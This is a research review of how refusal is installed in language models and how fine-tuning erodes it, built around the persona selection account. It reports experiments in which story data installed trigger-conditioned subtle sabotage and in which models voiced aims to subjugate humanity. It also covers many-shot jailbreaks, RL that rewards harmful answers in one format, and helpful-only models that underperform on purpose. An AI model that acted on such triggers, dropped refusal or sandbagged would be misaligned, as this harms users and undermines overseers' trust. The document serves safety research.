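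*The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Characters who would have given the training response gain weight, and characters who would have said something else lose it. Bayes' rule expresses the same idea:

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about what the Assistant is like, $P(h)$ is its weight before the example, and $P(y \mid x, h)$ is the probability that such a character would give response $y$ to input $x$. Training leaves a spread of possible Assistants, so a prompt can still shift the weight among them. A very long prompt full of conversations in which an assistant helps with harmful requests can get a model to help with them too. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the prompt being overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in this conversation complies with everything.

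This account helps explain some otherwise strange results. Models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it later expressed a wish to harm people. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. A model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. In both cases, the model seems to have become more like the sort of person who would have written the training responses. Studies of activations also suggest that models represent the Assistant partly with features they use for human characters.

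Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. One difficulty is that researchers can find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests, although such strings wouldn't persuade any recognisable character. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings disrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant without changing the character. They may be right, but this explanation makes the account harder to test, because a defender could explain almost any uncharacteristic behaviour the same way.

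### What the account predicts about refusal

If training selects among characters, behaviours that suit the Assistant should be easy to install and others harder. This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose each training example is twice as likely if the Assistant has a certain trait as if it does not. Each example then doubles the odds that the Assistant has the trait. A trait with a starting probability of 10% becomes more likely than not after 4 examples, while one that starts at 0.1% needs 10.

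These numbers are only an illustration, because real training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly and real examples repeat much of the same information. In this example, only six more examples make up for a hundredfold difference in starting probability. A poor fit should therefore matter most when the training data is small or indirect, and much less when the model is trained on thousands of clear demonstrations.

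Declining to help with a bank robbery suits a helpful and harmless Assistant, so the account predicts that this kind of refusal is easy to install. Kim and Kim found that a few hundred examples were enough, which is consistent with this prediction. Refusing all questions about gambling suits the Assistant less well, so it should take more evidence to install.

When a behaviour fits the character badly, the model may resist it, but the model could also learn the behaviour by changing the character. A model trained to turn down harmless questions might become a curt or prudish assistant instead of a helpful one with an extra rule, and it would then refuse too much on other subjects. Kim and Kim saw over-refusal after training on stock refusals, which is consistent with this, but their evidence about single risky words supports a simpler explanation.

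The wording of a refusal could matter for the same reason. If a developer doesn't want a model to reveal its system prompt (the instructions the developer gives it before the conversation starts), Marks and colleagues recommend training it to say that it can't share the prompt rather than that it doesn't know of one. The second answer is false, so training on it would favour a character willing to lie. Training a model to refuse harmful requests by pretending not to understand them would carry the same risk.

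The account also implies that removing refusal could change other behaviours, which matters to developers who train helpful-only models. Marks and colleagues expect that if an Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will also have related preferences, such as preferring not to be retrained to answer them.

### Learning from people in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a model picks up behaviour from characters who are not AI systems. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about everyday advice, such as how to plan a trip. In 5,900 of them, a knowledgeable helper gave good advice to a polite person. In the other 100 (1.7%), the person became insulting partway through, and the helper stayed friendly but began giving subtly harmful advice. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant wrote it, so the assistant never gave harmful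 advice to its user.

A second model then played a user who wanted advice on twelve new situations. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where this user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, a trained model gave safe advice at first but recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

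GPT-4.1 trained on harmless stories alone gave harmful advice after 0.9% of insults, so the 100 sabotage stories raised the log-odds of harmful advice by about 3.0. A larger share of sabotage stories raised the rate further. The pattern was similar in Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, though it sometimes gave harmful advice even without the sabotage stories. The researchers read some of these conversations and found that the model dropped its earlier safe advice because it interpreted the insult as a rejection of that advice.

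This result is some evidence that indirect data can install a conditional behaviour. The model learned to sabotage selectively in response to a trigger, though at a modest rate, even though sabotage conflicts with the Assistant's role and appeared only in stories about other people. As in the experiment with women's names, however, the trigger was easier to recognise than a harmful purpose.

The model could also pick up an attitude that no character put into words. In another set of stories, helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories in which the helpers liked spreadsheets, 16% after stories in which they disliked them, and 43% after neutral stories. Reluctance to do certain tasks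 is one part of refusal, though these helpers never refused a request.

### Which characters the Assistant copies

The researchers then put stories about two kinds of helper, friendly and dismissive, in the same training set. When someone told them not to do something, the friendly helpers began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The set had 4,000 stories about each kind, and the researchers repeated the training with the quirks swapped in case one was easier to learn.

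The Assistant showed the friendly helper's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. The researchers call this the *affinity effect*, because the model copied the characters who most resembled the Assistant. When both characters were polite but one gave help and the other asked for it, the gap was much smaller, with the helper's quirk appearing in about 30% of conversations and the help-seeker's in about 20%.

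Even an incidental detail affected how much the Assistant copied. In a further experiment with GPT-4.1, the helpers differed only in the university named on items such as a cup or a sweatshirt. The Assistant copied the quirk of helpers from elite universities such as Yale 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less famous ones, although it had not been trained to present itself as a graduate of any university. Whether the character was a person or an AI seemed to matter less, since in preliminary tests stories about AI systems did not produce much more copying than stories about people.

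But the model had learned both quirks. When a system prompt told it to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's quirk. A behaviour can therefore be present in a model but attached to a character the model does not normally play, so a test of the default Assistant would miss it.

The affinity effect suggests that a developer writing stories or articles about refusal should give the refusals to a character who is otherwise warm, competent and helpful. A brusque official who turns everyone away would probably influence the Assistant less. It would also make sense for the same character to help with harmless requests that resemble the refused ones. This advice is an extrapolation, because *Story Imprinting* did not use refusal as a quirk. Its stories also made up the whole training set in the main experiments. Simple quirks survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary chats,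 but a base model copied the characters much less when they mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data.

### Where the stories conflict with persona selection

*Story Imprinting* argues that its results complicate the persona selection model. A third-person story about two people is not direct evidence about the Assistant, so it is unclear why training on one should change the Assistant. The quirks are also arbitrary. Pretraining text is unlikely to contain a helpful adviser who talks about bees when told not to do something, so training can't simply have selected an existing character with that quirk.

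The researchers propose that the model matches patterns in its internal state. When a friendly helper in a story meets the trigger, the model enters a certain state and learns to produce the quirk from it. A friendly Assistant meeting the same trigger puts the model into a similar state, so it produces the quirk again. A dismissive helper leads to a less similar state, so the quirk transfers less.

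Marks and colleagues can partly answer this, because in their account models can still learn new things about the Assistant after pretraining, including from statements about it, and a story about one friendly helper could be weak evidence about friendly helpers in general. The affinity effect also supports part of their view, since it suggests that the model represents the Assistant as similar to certain people. But the stories are evidence against the idea that training only *selects* a character. Training can also give new habits to a whole class of characters, and the Assistant may acquire those habits because it belongs to that class.

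The prediction about resistance also needs adjusting. Subtle sabotage fits the Assistant very poorly, yet 100 stories were enough to partly install it. Whether the character showing a behaviour suits the Assistant may matter more than whether the behaviour does. This remains uncertain because the experiments used different numbers of stories, and partly different models, for the sabotage and the harmless quirks.

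### Training one trait and getting another

A model can also learn about a character but show none of its traits until later training brings them out. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented three characters, each with two unrelated traits. They trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text. They then trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two traits, and tested for the other.

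Training on the documents alone had almost no effect on behaviour, and the second trait stayed at 0%. Training on the first trait alone did not produce the second either. But after both kinds of training, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model trained to show an interest in quantum mechanics said it aimed to subjugate humanity, because the documents described a character with both traits.

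One possible objection is that the documents had made the second trait ready to appear after any further training. To check this, Hahm and colleagues took Qwen3.5-9B after the document stage and trained it on similar traits that the documents had not mentioned, such as a love of eagles in place of owls. The second trait then appeared in at most 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% in the same model after training on the trait from the documents. A prompt asking for the first trait also brought out the second, without any further training:

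| Trait trained or prompted | Second trait | Second trait after training on two similar traits instead | Second trait after prompting for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of owls | Love of acacia trees | 0% and 9% | 56% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aim of conquering humanity | 0% and 10% | 47% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 0% and 4% | 45% |

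These rates come from 10 responses to each of 10 questions per trait, so they are less precise than rates from 100 separate questions. Refusal was not one of the traits.

Even so, the experiment offers a good explanation for why training on documents sometimes seems to fail. After training on articles about a refusing assistant, a model may still comply because nothing has led it to take on that assistant's character. Training it on a few demonstrations of another trait from the articles, such as how the assistant greets users, might bring out the refusals too, and this would be easy to test. One risk is that documents describing a refusing assistant as preachy or suspicious could lead the model to associate those traits with refusal.

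Hahm and colleagues based their design partly on the persona selection model, and their main result fits it well. Another result fits less well. The first character had traits A and B, and they added documents about a second character with traits B and C. Training Qwen3.5-9B on A then brought out C in 64% to 100% of responses, although no document had described A and C together. Simply selecting the first character would not explain why the model showed C. The model seems to have followed a chain of associations between traits, which is closer to the pattern matching in *Story Imprinting*.

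### How readily models learn other traits

Models can learn a trait almost completely when the training data shows it directly, even if the Assistant is not supposed to have that trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on examples of either sycophancy or *hallucination* (making up facts). The traits appeared in 4% to 34% of the models' responses before training and in 89% to 100% after.

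Each figure comes from a single training run, and the test measured only how often the trait appeared when the questions invited it. Direct training installs refusal nearly as well by that measure. Refusal looks much harder to install mostly because it must not appear everywhere, while this trait can.

The result weakens the prediction that traits foreign to the Assistant are hard to train in. It is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which enough direct examples outweigh a low starting probability.

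The models refused far less often after the hallucination training than after the sycophancy training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 61% of HarmBench requests after the hallucination training, compared with 8% after the sycophancy training. The rates were 72% and 20% for the smaller Qwen model, and 91% and 48% for the larger one. One persona-based explanation is that a character who makes things up is also careless about harm. It is at least as likely that the models learned from the hallucination data to answer whatever they were asked, as happened to the Mistral model trained on Catholic views but no refusals.

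Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sorted a much wider range of traits. They covered 53, including empathy, sarcasm and curiosity, in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They did not fine-tune either model. For each trait, they compared activations from responses that showed it with activations from responses that did not, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. This is called *steering*. A judge scored how strongly each trait appeared, from 0 to 100:

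| Label | Score without steering | Average gain from steering | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | at least 70 | at most 10 | 24 traits | 29 traits |
| Steerable | under 70 | at least 10 | 28 traits | 18 traits |
| Intractable | under 70 | at most 10, or no usable direction | 1 trait | 6 traits |

The natural traits included all nine that concerned carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, which fits the picture of a helpful Assistant. But steering also shifted most of the other traits, and its largest effects were on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, none of which suits the Assistant. The difference is partly a ceiling effect, because the natural traits had little room to rise.

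One of the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b was evil. The model refused to write the evil responses that the method needed, so there was nothing to compare. Zeng and colleagues then took a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it worked on the original, although the model still sometimes refused in its written reasoning. A trait can therefore be labelled "intractable" because the standard method failed, even if the model has the trait. The label is also weak evidence about fine-tuning, which changes the weights and could succeed where adding a fixed direction fails. Refusal was not among the 53 traits.

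### How far a persona shifts refusal

If refusal belongs to the Assistant's character, giving the model a different character should change how often it refuses. The quickest way to test this is with a system prompt. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, used 15 one-sentence personas, including an unfiltered AI with no restrictions, a paediatrician talking to worried parents, and someone extremely agreeable. The table shows how often three small chat models refused without a persona, and how often a persona changed the model's decision on the same request:

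| Model | Harmful requests refused | Decisions changed | Harmless requests refused | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94% | 9% | 22% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 77% | 18% | 25% | 20% |

Comparing overall refusal rates would miss some of these changes. Across personas and datasets, the Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests moved by only 6.4 points on average, while 12.4% of its decisions changed. About a quarter of the changed decisions must have gone against the overall shift. Ordinary professions and personality traits also changed refusal, not just personas that invite misconduct.

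A persona can strengthen refusal too. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) put a detailed description of a safety monitor in the prompt. Refusal of attacks in the JailbreakBench benchmark rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A minimal version of the persona had about half the effect.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports that the content of a persona affected refusals less than its presence did. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b often refused to divide points between two arbitrary groups. It refused far less often when told that it was warm and cooperative, or that it was sceptical and comfortable with disagreement. Because these opposite descriptions had a similar effect, the drop in refusals can't come simply from the model acting out the trait it was given.

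The evidence on the other side is thin. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how their own answers would change if part of the prompt were removed. In one task, that part was a system prompt giving the *user* a role, such as a fiction writer. They say good training data was hard to collect partly because safety training tends to make a model refuse almost every adversarial request, so removing the role rarely changes the result. They don't report a rate. The other studies changed the model's role instead of the user's, and a model could well treat a novelist's request like anyone else's but respond differently when told that it is a novelist itself.

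### Does the direction of the shift explain the disagreement?

If a model already refuses nearly every harmful request, a persona that strengthens refusal would appear to do nothing, and one that weakens it could appear to have little effect. Lowering the log-odds of refusal by 1 reduces a 99% refusal rate to 97.3%, but a 71% rate to 47%. A strongly trained model could therefore seem almost unaffected by personas even if they shift its log-odds of refusal as much as a weaker model's.

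This probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but other results don't fit. Cao found that Gemma, without a persona, refused 99% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 direct harmful requests. Giving it a persona changed its refusal rate by 13.7 points on average. The rate could rise by at most one point, so nearly all of this change was a drop in refusals, despite the high starting rate.

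Hu and colleagues also tested models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's worked answers, which included no safety examples. These models refused 0% of harmful requests, which left the most room for an increase, but no persona made them refuse any, including the safety monitor. Hu and colleagues conclude that a persona can only amplify behaviour that has survived training. A persona's effect seems to depend on the starting refusal rate, the direction in which the persona pushes that rate, and the model's training history. It also depends on whether the prompt describes the model or the user.

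### Making refusal hold across personas

Installing refusal in the default Assistant does not necessarily install it in the characters that customers create with system prompts. Cao tried to fix this by training each model to behave under a persona as it did without one, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

The simplest version was supervised fine-tuning on the model's own replies without the persona. It cut the share of changed decisions on harmful requests to 4–8%, but slightly increased over-refusal and lowered accuracy on general tests by 1.5 to 3.8 points. A second version kept part of the model's activations close to their values without a persona. It reduced the share of changed decisions to 4–6%, left accuracy almost unchanged, and raised refusal of harmful requests in all three models, to 92% in Gemma.

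The improvement extended to three personas that Cao had left out of training: a survivalist, a museum guide and a very curious person. With the second version, the share of decisions on harmful requests that changed fell from 12% to 7% in Llama, from 9% to 4% in Qwen and from 14% to 5% in Gemma. Three personas is a small sample, and a determined user can write a far more elaborate one. The results are still good evidence that fine-tuning can make refusal depend less on the character if the training data includes more than one character.

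## Checking whether refusal survives later training

Developers and their customers often keep training a model after its safety training. A hospital might adapt a chat model to medical consultations without wanting to change what it refuses. To test for dangerous abilities, some researchers need a model that complies with every request, so they remove refusal on purpose.

### Erosion by harmless data

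Cao and colleagues measured how much refusal eroded in seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train each model on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets, with three seeds per dataset. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions with answers), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). A judge then labelled each model's answers to 288 harmful requests. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

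Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rises in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. The maths and medical data usually changed compliance by no more than a few points, and often lowered it slightly. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, as a range across datasets and seeds:

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After maths or medical data |
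|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 10–24% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 7–48% | 0.3% (medical), 24–36% (maths) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10–36% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

Training on the maths problems damaged refusal in OLMo-2-13B slightly more than training on Alpaca did, but it left refusal intact in the other six models. A developer who had tested only those six would have concluded that maths data is safe.

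The 10-point threshold also misses some damage. After one run on Code-Alpaca, OLMo's compliance rose from 1.0% to 6.9%, which counts as keeping refusal. After one run on Alpaca, Qwen3-32B's rose from 2.1% to 13.2%, which counts as weakened refusal. Both increases are about 2.0 in log-odds.

The form of the training data seems to matter more than its subject. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that training a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors reduced its refusal of HarmBench requests from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, training on medical exam questions did not weaken refusal in any of the models. One likely reason is that a consultation is an open conversation in which the doctor always tries to help, as in Alpaca and Dolly, while an exam question has a short,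 fixed answer. The two studies also used different models and amounts of data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models from different developers with the general models they came from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

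### How the training method affects erosion

Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did on the same instruction data. When Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance reached 54–84% in the first and 41–71% in the second. These rates are less certain than those for LoRA because the answers were less fluent and the two judges agreed on them less often (93.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% for LoRA).

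The random seed alone could change how much refusal survived. After training on the same programming data, Qwen3-14B complied with 10%, 13% or 36% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. The gap between the best and worst seeds was usually much smaller, with a median of 5 percentage points.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the questions, the answers or the fine-tuning process itself caused the damage. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human-written or borrowed answers with answers from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model they were about to train. The model trained on its own answers was far less harmful than the one trained on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, it became slightly safer after one pass through the data, but further passes reversed this. Most of the erosion therefore comes from something about unfamiliar answers, perhaps their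 style or format, rather than from the questions or the process.

In RL, a model also learns from answers it has written itself. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with RL on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. Across five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points after SFT and fell by about 3 after RL.

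That average makes RL look a little better than it should, because several of the RL models started from base models with little refusal to lose. One of them went from 62.6% harmful answers to 38.0% on the largest test set. The fairest comparison is between versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model. It gave harmful answers to 9.9% of that set before further training, 15.7% after RL on maths, and 27.5% and 50.3% after two kinds of SFT on worked reasoning. RL caused some erosion, though much less than SFT, but the three further-trained versions came from different teams with different data, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

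Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why RL should preserve safety. Suppose a model can answer a request in several ways, and that an answer of type $r$ is correct with probability $g(r)$ and safe with probability $s(r)$. RL rewards correct answers and penalises drift from the original model, with a penalty of strength $\beta$. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each type of answer by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The share of safe answers changes by at most

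$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's answers. If correctness has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and the share of safe answers stays the same.

No answer to a harmful request earns a maths reward, so the formula predicts that training on maths won't erode refusal. But the formula treats each request separately. A real model uses the same weights for every request, so training on maths can still change how it responds to harmful ones, as seems to have happened in the 32-billion-parameter model.

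### What a model still recognises when it refuses less

Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes unchanged to every fine-tuned model, including 15 versions of an eighth chat model and the 18 models from full fine-tuning. The probes could still distinguish the requests in all 138 fine-tuned models, and they also showed where the change happened inside the models. Using unchanged probes tested whether each model still represented the information in the same way, whereas training new ones would have shown only that it was still present in some form.

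They read the activations at two points. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that comes between the request and the reply, so the model's next step is to produce the first word of its answer. At each point they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful requests} - \text{mean score on harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

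Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that survived. The table shows medians, except where noted:

| Measure | End of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Separation left where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Separation left where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests that the probe missed where refusal weakened | at most 3% | 39% |

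The loss came just before the reply, where the scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which had stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the score for the request for help robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, but was 1.01 after training on maths problems.

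The drift also matched behaviour within a single model. Just before the reply, the requests that models answered had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused, although the two groups had nearly the same score at the end of the request. After 25 of the 200 training steps, the models whose refusal would weaken had already lost half of the separation, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

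Some of this change has nothing to do with harm. Fine-tuning teaches a model new ways to begin its answers, so it is bound to change the activations just before the reply. As a check, the researchers also trained a probe to tell long requests from short ones. It lost separation at the same point, with 0.58 left where refusal weakened and 0.72 where it held. The harmfulness probe lost more separation than the length probe where refusal weakened, and less where it held. In each of the eight models, the harmfulness probe had less separation left after every fine-tune that weakened refusal than after any that did not. The same was true of the length probe in only two models.

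The experiment shows that models still recognise plainly harmful requests, but it is weaker evidence about borderline ones. The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other benchmarks, the models whose refusal had weakened kept 84% of the original separation, measured at the end of the request. Even the original models were much worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones written to look harmful, with probe scores from 0.67 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

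A probe also can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects, and the researchers don't claim that the drift causes the loss of refusal. The second reading point is close to where other researchers measure the refusal direction, so the probe there may detect a tendency to refuse more than a judgement about harm. In the original models, that probe also flagged 47–83% of the harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse.

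### Models trained to comply with everything

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined five *helpful-only* models, which are meant to comply with all requests: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two models based on Qwen.

Most of the models complied with almost every harmful request, but the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Little is public about how their developers trained them, so the refusals could remain because refusal is hard to remove or because the training was light.

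Other traces of refusal appeared only after a model had complied. When a user questioned a harmful answer, Sonnet 4.5 and one of the Qwen models often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate. A test that stopped at the first reply would have counted refusal as completely removed. Training a model only to give harmful answers teaches it nothing new about how to discuss them afterwards, so it may express regret simply because the original Assistant would have, rather than from a hidden reluctance.

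Most of the models also kept answering harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. This suggests that training had broken their refusal without making them better at following instructions. Several also agreed with users who expressed delusions, and three showed signs of emergent misalignment.

The researchers then trained their own helpful-only models, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple training on compliance reproduced many of these problems. The models very often expressed regret when asked about their harmful answers, and the Haiku model described refusing harmful requests as one of its values. The training was entirely in English, but the loss of refusal carried over to Chinese, where compliance was also high.

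As a control, the researchers replaced the compliance data with the same amount of harmless data. Harmful compliance stayed low, so fine-tuning alone had not removed refusal. This is compatible with the damage from Alpaca, because Cao and colleagues also found that some harmless data left refusal intact. A control of this kind therefore only shows that the particular data it used did not remove refusal.

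The researchers also trained several base models on harmless maths conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, and some often refused harmful requests. The maths data would not have taught them to refuse, so this behaviour probably came from pretraining, as it did in the untuned base models that already refuse some requests. If fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, a property called elasticity, that drift might sometimes strengthen refusal.

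### Giving a helpful-only model a consistent character

Character training reduced most of these remaining problems. The researchers wrote a description of an assistant that is helpful-only by design, then trained models on questions about it during SFT and RL. They also trained some models on synthetic documents about it. Compliance with harmful requests stayed high, while regret and emergent misalignment became less common. The models also got better at refusing when a system prompt told them to.

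The models trained on documents very rarely expressed regret about the harmful reply, and usually said they had no feelings or ethical qualms about it. They also seldom mentioned the written description in their reasoning, whereas the Haiku model trained only on questions often cited it to justify complying. Even so, when asked how they had been trained, they often said they were helpful, honest and harmless. The Haiku version sometimes said, when asked, that it tried to refuse harmful requests, but it attributed this to developer instructions rather than its own morals.

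These results fit the persona selection model reasonably well. Simple compliance training changes what the Assistant does but leaves much of its character in place, so the model disowns its behaviour. Training that supplies a new character removes more of this conflict between character and behaviour. But the models trained on documents were more likely to deliberately do badly on arithmetic when doing well would interfere with a goal they had been given. Many helpful-only models were also less likely to offer sympathy to a user in distress.

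### RL that rewards harmful answers

Character training can also aim to make a model more resistant to harmful requests, and later RL can work against this. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution with instructions to avoid harm, be honest, prefer six listed cheeses and favour American companies. The cheese and company preferences were unrelated to refusal and nearly absent from the original model, so the researchers could track how well each part of the character survived.

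They then used RL to reward harmful answers, but only when the request appeared in one unusual format. For ordinary harmful requests, the training penalised compliance. The table shows the share of new requests in the rewarded format that got a seriously harmful answer:

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No character training | 82% | 92% |
| Character training | about 60% | 85–91% |
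| Character training, with the constitution still rewarded on other requests | 16–32% | about 65% |

Character training therefore slowed the loss of refusal but did not prevent it. A model trained on the same constitution without its rule against harm gave harmful answers 59% of the time after 60 steps, so that rule does not explain the delay. Reminding the models of their constitution lowered the rate of harmful answers somewhat, but it stayed well above its original level.

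The models still mostly refused ordinary harmful requests, so a standard test would have shown little wrong, even though RL had changed the condition that triggers refusal. The problem was easier to see in the models' written reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not cover the request, for instance because the weapon was small. The model without character training did so before 34% of its harmful answers.

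Before the later RL, the models almost always showed both unrelated preferences, choosing a listed cheese and, after the full character training, an American company. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, though it fell to 46% in one run that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The preference for American companies often weakened, even when the later training was harmless. After a control run in which harmless requests replaced the harmful ones in the unusual format, models chose a listed cheese 90–99.7% of the time but an American company only 19–89% of the time. Ordinary RL on fixing software bugs reduced the preference for American companies to 60% in one model and 77% in another.

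Refusal of ordinary requests held up better than the preference for American companies, but the comparison favours refusal because both the main runs and the harmless control kept penalising harmful answers to ordinary requests. This training maintained that part of refusal. A fairer comparison would leave harmful requests out of the later RL. The cheese preference may have lasted because it needs only a list of names, while choosing between companies involves weighing other qualities. This is hard to settle with one model and one character-training run per constitution.

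### What to test again after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model needs a new test of refusal in every language it will serve, even if the training data looks harmless. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge flagged 5.2% of its Korean answers to harmful requests as unsafe or controversial before training and 17.9% afterwards. The rate in English barely changed, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem. The Korean rate still rose to about 18% when the training data contained no Korean.

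The judge needs checking as well. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing whether they came from the original or the fine-tuned model. All three found a rise in unsafe answers, but it was only about 40–75% as large as the rise the judge found. One of the researchers had earlier read smaller samples and found no clear rise. On harmless prompts, the judge flagged the fine-tuned model's Korean answers 5.5 percentage points more often than the original's, which suggests that it was partly reacting to the new style. Nikkumbh and colleagues therefore recommend running the same judge on harmless prompts and having a native speaker read a blinded sample.

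Behaviours other than refusal can also drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which long fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models less resistant to sycophancy. It also warns that a model can do well on questions that resemble its safety training while its other behaviour gets worse. The RL experiment with the unusual request format is a clear example of this, so the new test should include harmful requests in several formats.

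Developers should repeat these tests after any repair. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed 47 of the original model's refusals into the training data, with five copies of each. This kept the Korean rate at 6.2% in two runs, compared with 15.5% and 18.9% without the added refusals, but over-refusal in English rose from 9.6% to about 15%. The refusals came from the same benchmark as the test requests, which may make the repair look better than it is. *SafeTune* describes one run in which the repair failed badly because it adjusted the clinical model's weights too strongly, cutting the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

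Tests of a helpful-only model should continue past the first answer. A developer could ask the model to evaluate its harmful reply, and check whether it refuses when instructed to in a system prompt.

### How well refusal holds

Refusal is not hard to erode in most of the chat models tested here. A short round of training on harmless instructions can be enough. Refusal holds up much better under training on narrow task data and under RL with checkable answers, but not reliably, as the maths result in OLMo shows.

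Refusal is also easy to remove if the only aim is a high compliance rate. It is harder to produce a model that complies, stands by its answers and describes itself accurately. That difficulty is most of the remaining support for the claim that safety behaviours can be hard to install or remove by fine-tuning, but it concerns the Assistant's wider character more than refusal itself. Refusal is not clearly more fragile than other trained behaviours, since a preference for American companies also faded under harmless RL.

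## Looking for the cause in the model's representations

Two hundred training steps on harmless instructions can remove much of a chat model's refusal, but training it to refuse only harmful requests takes carefully chosen data. One hypothesis that would explain both facts is that fine-tuning easily strengthens or weakens what a model already represents, but does not easily create a new condition for when a behaviour should appear.

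### Changing a tendency or building a condition

A simple formula separates the parts of this claim:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = b + w\,h(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses request $x$, and $h(x)$ is how strongly its activations mark the request as harmful. The weight $w$ is how much that signal affects the reply, and $b$ is the model's general readiness to refuse. Real models are more complicated, but in these terms the hypothesis is that fine-tuning can change $b$ easily and $w$ fairly easily, but $h$ is hard to change if the model does not already represent the right distinction.

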